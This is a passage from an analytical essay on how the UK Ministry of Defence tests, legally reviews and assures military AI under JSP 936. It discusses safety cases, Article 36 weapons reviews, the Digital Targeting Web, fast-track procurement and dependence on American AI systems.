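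Since then the government has kept to voluntary international measures. In October 2026 Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), cited UN discussions, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty.

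### Testing and the safety case

As written, the testing rules in JSP 936 are good. Teams must keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate, and an independent team uses the verification data to check the model. Teams must also test the AI across the conditions it was designed for, including realistic extreme cases, and show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. After an update, they must test old behavior as well as new. JSP 936 doesn't specify a number of trials, so the statistical problem is the same as in the United States.

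Under the British rulebook, a team that replaces people or older software with AI may argue that the new system performs at least as well overall. This argument, called "Globally At Least Equivalent", has no clear counterpart in Directive 3000.09. It gives officials a standard they can measure, which is better than asking whether an error rate feels acceptable.

The weakness of comparing performance "globally" is that software can make fewer errors overall but more errors on protected objects. Suppose trained observers look at 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them ambulances, and misidentify 40, including one ambulance. Software that misidentifies only 20 vehicles, including eight ambulances, is better overall, but most people would not want to use it. Officials should therefore ask for separate comparisons for hospitals, ambulances and other protected objects.

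British engineers also have to include AI in a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the radar-hunting drone, the main claim might be that it will not attack civilian radars inside its approved area. The team would support that claim with others, for example that the drone stays inside the boundary and that its two sensors rarely make the same mistake. Each claim needs evidence, so a reader can see if, for example, the claim about the sensors rests on tests in only one desert.

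A bad safety case can create false confidence. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it was full of errors and should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had not caught the mistakes. A team could make a similar assumption about a target recognizer that has done well in every exercise.

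Haddon-Cave's review led the ministry to set up a stronger aviation regulator, and since 2015 the Defence Safety Authority has combined the ministry's safety regulators. The authority is part of the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and operate equipment. It sets and enforces safety rules and investigates accidents without assigning blame. The United States Congress is only now considering a central repository for AI failures, so Britain may be better placed to learn from accidents. It is less clear whether the authority would investigate a target recognizer that repeatedly mistook farm trucks for launchers in combat, because it focuses on accidents rather than the choice of targets.

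The authority also has a lot to work out. In 2022 the ministry wrote that the authority would examine how to assure AI in the future. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry and the authority's maritime regulator were still defining how to regulate and classify these vessels. Settling the rules before the Navy has many such vessels is sensible, but any that enter service before the rules are ready may have to follow ones written for crewed ships.

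No British body does quite the same job as DOT&E. The armed services' trials units test equipment, safety regulators check it, and the National Audit Office examines whether programs give value for money, but none of them publishes a yearly assessment of which weapons proved effective in realistic tests. DOT&E has lost half its staff but still publishes its ratings, which found only four of 11 systems fully effective in fiscal 2025.

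### Legal reviews as a treaty duty

Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, so Article 36 obliges it to review new weapons, and a defense secretary could not lawfully abolish the reviews by changing a policy. According to a 2016 ministry guide, military lawyers from all three services carry out the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's think tank. They are separate from the teams buying the weapon but work for the same ministry. Neither the 2022 policy nor JSP 936 names the reviewers, and the arrangement may have changed.

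The treaty also covers more than American policy does, because it applies to means and methods of warfare, and the 2022 policy accepts that all new ones need a review. Department of Defense lawyers did not have to review the three targeting programs that the US Army linked in 2020, but British lawyers would have a strong reason to examine similar software as a new means of warfare. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, told Parliament that AI can strain humanitarian law in decision support as well as in weapons that fire by themselves.

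It may be hard to decide when such software is "new". A program might display tanks found by drones in March, rank them by importance in June and recommend which gun should fire at them in September. Each update is modest, but by September the program does something that a lawyer who reviewed it in March did not consider. A good rule would be to repeat the review whenever the software takes over another step between finding a target and attacking it.

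The treaty duty is also hard for outsiders to enforce. British courts do not generally enforce treaty obligations that Parliament has not written into domestic law, and the ministry does not publish its reviews. If lawyers approved a weapon on poor evidence, the public would probably find out only after something went wrong. As in the United States, a review can establish only that a weapon can be used lawfully.

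### The Digital Targeting Web

The hardest test of British procedures will probably be the Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to connect sensors, the people and software that make decisions, and weapons. The ministry announced it in May 2025, and the government pledged more than £1 billion for it a month later in its Strategic Defence Review. The government committed to a basic working version in 2026 and to delivering the web in 2027.

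RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from a London defense research institute, finds strong foundations but gaps in implementation. It recommends testing the network at realistic scale and increasing digital skills in the organizations that design, assure and operate it. It also recommends balancing assurance with operational pace, so that developers can release software securely in frequent small updates.

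Testing at realistic scale matters because a network can fail even when each part works. Suppose a drone reports a launcher at a farm and a satellite reports the same launcher a minute later with slightly different coordinates. Software that treats the two reports as separate launchers may send a second missile after the first has destroyed the target, just as rescuers arrive. Testers would not find that fault by checking the drone and the satellite separately.

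The Army is working on the decision-making stage. Drone Wars UK reports that 26 companies have won places on a contract to develop AI that supports the "Decide" part of targeting. Chris Cole, the group's director, told Computer Weekly that faster decisions would erode human oversight and "inevitably mean more civilian casualties". "Inevitably" is too strong, since the software could also warn officers about a nearby school, but the concern about time is reasonable. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a team of 20 shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

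Two recommendations in JSP 936 address this problem. When AI advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of information and where they came from. When AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert should check its output. An officer who followed both before the strike in Minab might have found a recent picture of the school. But both are worded as "should" rather than "must", so an officer in a hurry could skip them without breaking the rules. The ministry could fix this by making them compulsory for any program that nominates targets.

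The pressure for speed comes from the Ministry of Defence's leaders. In June 2026 the defense secretary, John Healey, and the ministry's other leaders announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a message to all staff. The taskforce's work includes AI-enabled swarms of uncrewed systems. The leaders asked staff to "be bold" and promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI. They also said the ministry would explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task".

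The last promise is very ambitious. A laboratory might quickly measure how often a model makes factual mistakes, but "any task" also includes recognizing launchers in snow or planning an air campaign, and each needs its own realistic data. The institute's expertise in testing general-purpose models would still be useful, especially since the ministry wants the most capable ones on its secret networks.

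Procurement is getting faster too. Since April 2026 the ministry has bought software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment through a three-month fast-track process, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Much of that delay probably did not make anyone safer. But three months leaves little time to collect independent verification data, write a safety case and complete a legal review, so teams will have to do some of this work after signing the contract. This can be safe if the contract gives them access to the model and its data and lets them withdraw when tests go badly. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that teams consider access to data and algorithms when drawing up contracts.

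The Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). A new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon, on a site of 545,000 square feet according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), will develop and test drones with industry. Having engineers and testers in one place makes it easier to fix faults, but the ministry will need someone outside the center to decide whether a drone has passed its tests. The United States will need the same independent check for its Autonomous Warfare Command.

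Changes of minister may slow the promised framework. Drone Wars UK reports that Healey resigned over the summer, Wes Streeting soon replaced his successor, Dan Jarvis, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The new ministers have continued to push for military AI, but no new legal and ethical framework appears to have been published by early December.

### When the weapon or software is American

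Britain buys many weapons from the United States and often fights beside it, so British troops will use AI that Americans designed and tested. American approval alone is not enough under JSP 936, which requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer to be satisfied, usually through delegated staff, that foreign AI meets British policy. The officer must also have a statement of ethical assurance for it. The ministry also promises to apply British legal and ethical rules to any AI it uses abroad.

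Article 36 requires Britain to review the legality of a weapon it acquires, even if the seller has already done so. British lawyers can use an American review as evidence, but the two countries have accepted different obligations. Britain, unlike the United States, has joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A British lawyer would therefore have to reject a drone that scatters bomblets over a column of trucks, however accurately it found the trucks, even though an American lawyer could approve it.

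The ministry may have no American legal review of targeting software to rely on. The United States did not treat the original Maven as a weapon needing review, and NATO bought a version of it in 2025 that British officers in the alliance's headquarters may use. If the software helps select targets for British aircraft, the ministry has good reason to conduct its own review. It would need to know how often the program makes mistakes, what data it uses and how old those data are.

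American test results are easier to reuse, within limits. If the US Army has flown a drone 300 times over desert without a failure, British testers gain little by repeating those flights. They would do better to spend their money testing the drone in Norway in winter, where British marines train. JSP 936 requires them to analyze any difference between the tested system and the one British forces will use. An export version might have different software, and British radios could interfere with it.

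To assess an American weapon, British officials need the original test data, including the failures. The supplier may regard the data as a trade secret, and the Department of Defense may consider some of it too sensitive to share. British officials would then have to run their own tests, accept a summary or buy something else. This choice is hardest in a war, when the American weapon may be the only one available.

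Large language models pose an even greater problem. JSP 936 requires teams to assure and document the provenance of all data used to train and test AI from outside suppliers. That is realistic for a recognizer trained on 100,000 labeled pictures, but the most capable general models learn from enormous collections of text and images that their makers do not usually disclose in full. Yet in the June letter the ministry's leaders promised to work with the US government to gain access to American frontier models. They will have to obtain unusual disclosures, tailor the requirement or use the models without meeting it. Tailoring may be reasonable for a model that summarizes supply reports, but one that ranks targets deserves stricter treatment.

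Many in Britain worry more about losing access to American technology. Cole and Wilkinson report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let Washington or an American company disable technology British forces depend on. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that using American technology reduces British sovereignty, but that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up the alliance. An unwanted update could cause as much trouble as a shutdown. If an American supplier changed a target recognizer overnight, British test results would no longer apply to the software troops were using. Contracts should let the ministry keep the old version until its testers have checked the new one.

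In September 2026 Burnham nonetheless announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to help the two forces work together. A month earlier he had signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. Those data are valuable because peacetime testers rarely see real enemies trying to hide. But they come from one war, and a recognizer trained on muddy Russian trucks in Ukrainian fields may not work well at a port in the Gulf. British testers would have to show that the data fit the place where troops will use the recognizer.

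### Could a British commission reach the same judgment?

The American commission judged that existing procedures can ensure AI-enabled weapons are safe, reliable and used lawfully. A British commission could defend part of that claim more easily. The ministry's AI policy covers targeting software, so it would at least apply to a British version of the Minab targeting process. A treaty requires the ministry's legal reviews, and its safety regulators are separate from the buyers.

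The words "existing" and "capable" would be harder to justify. In 2024 the ministry described its rulebook as an aim that teams could not yet fully meet. JSP 936 is also only a policy, so the ministry can rewrite or tailor it without a vote in Parliament. The leaders who wrote to staff in June plan a new framework. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry puts its rules into practice, which suggests they do not think the present arrangements are enough.

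Most of all, the commission would lack evidence. To judge whether the approvals work, it would need to know how many AI projects there were at each risk level, how many of them officials had rejected or restricted, and how often teams had tailored a compulsory requirement. To judge the testing, it would need results from a few real systems, including how they performed in conditions their designers had not expected. It would also need to know how many qualified people check this work. The ministry could give most of this to a parliamentary committee in private and publish totals from which an enemy would learn very little.

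The ministry would also need an honest count of its mistakes in war. By 2023 British aircraft had dropped or fired more than 4,000 bombs and missiles at Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and the ministry had acknowledged one civilian death. Airwars and other investigators believe the true number is higher. If the ministry missed deaths in that campaign, it could also miss deaths caused by a faulty target recognizer, and it would lack a reliable baseline for judging whether AI had made British attacks safer.
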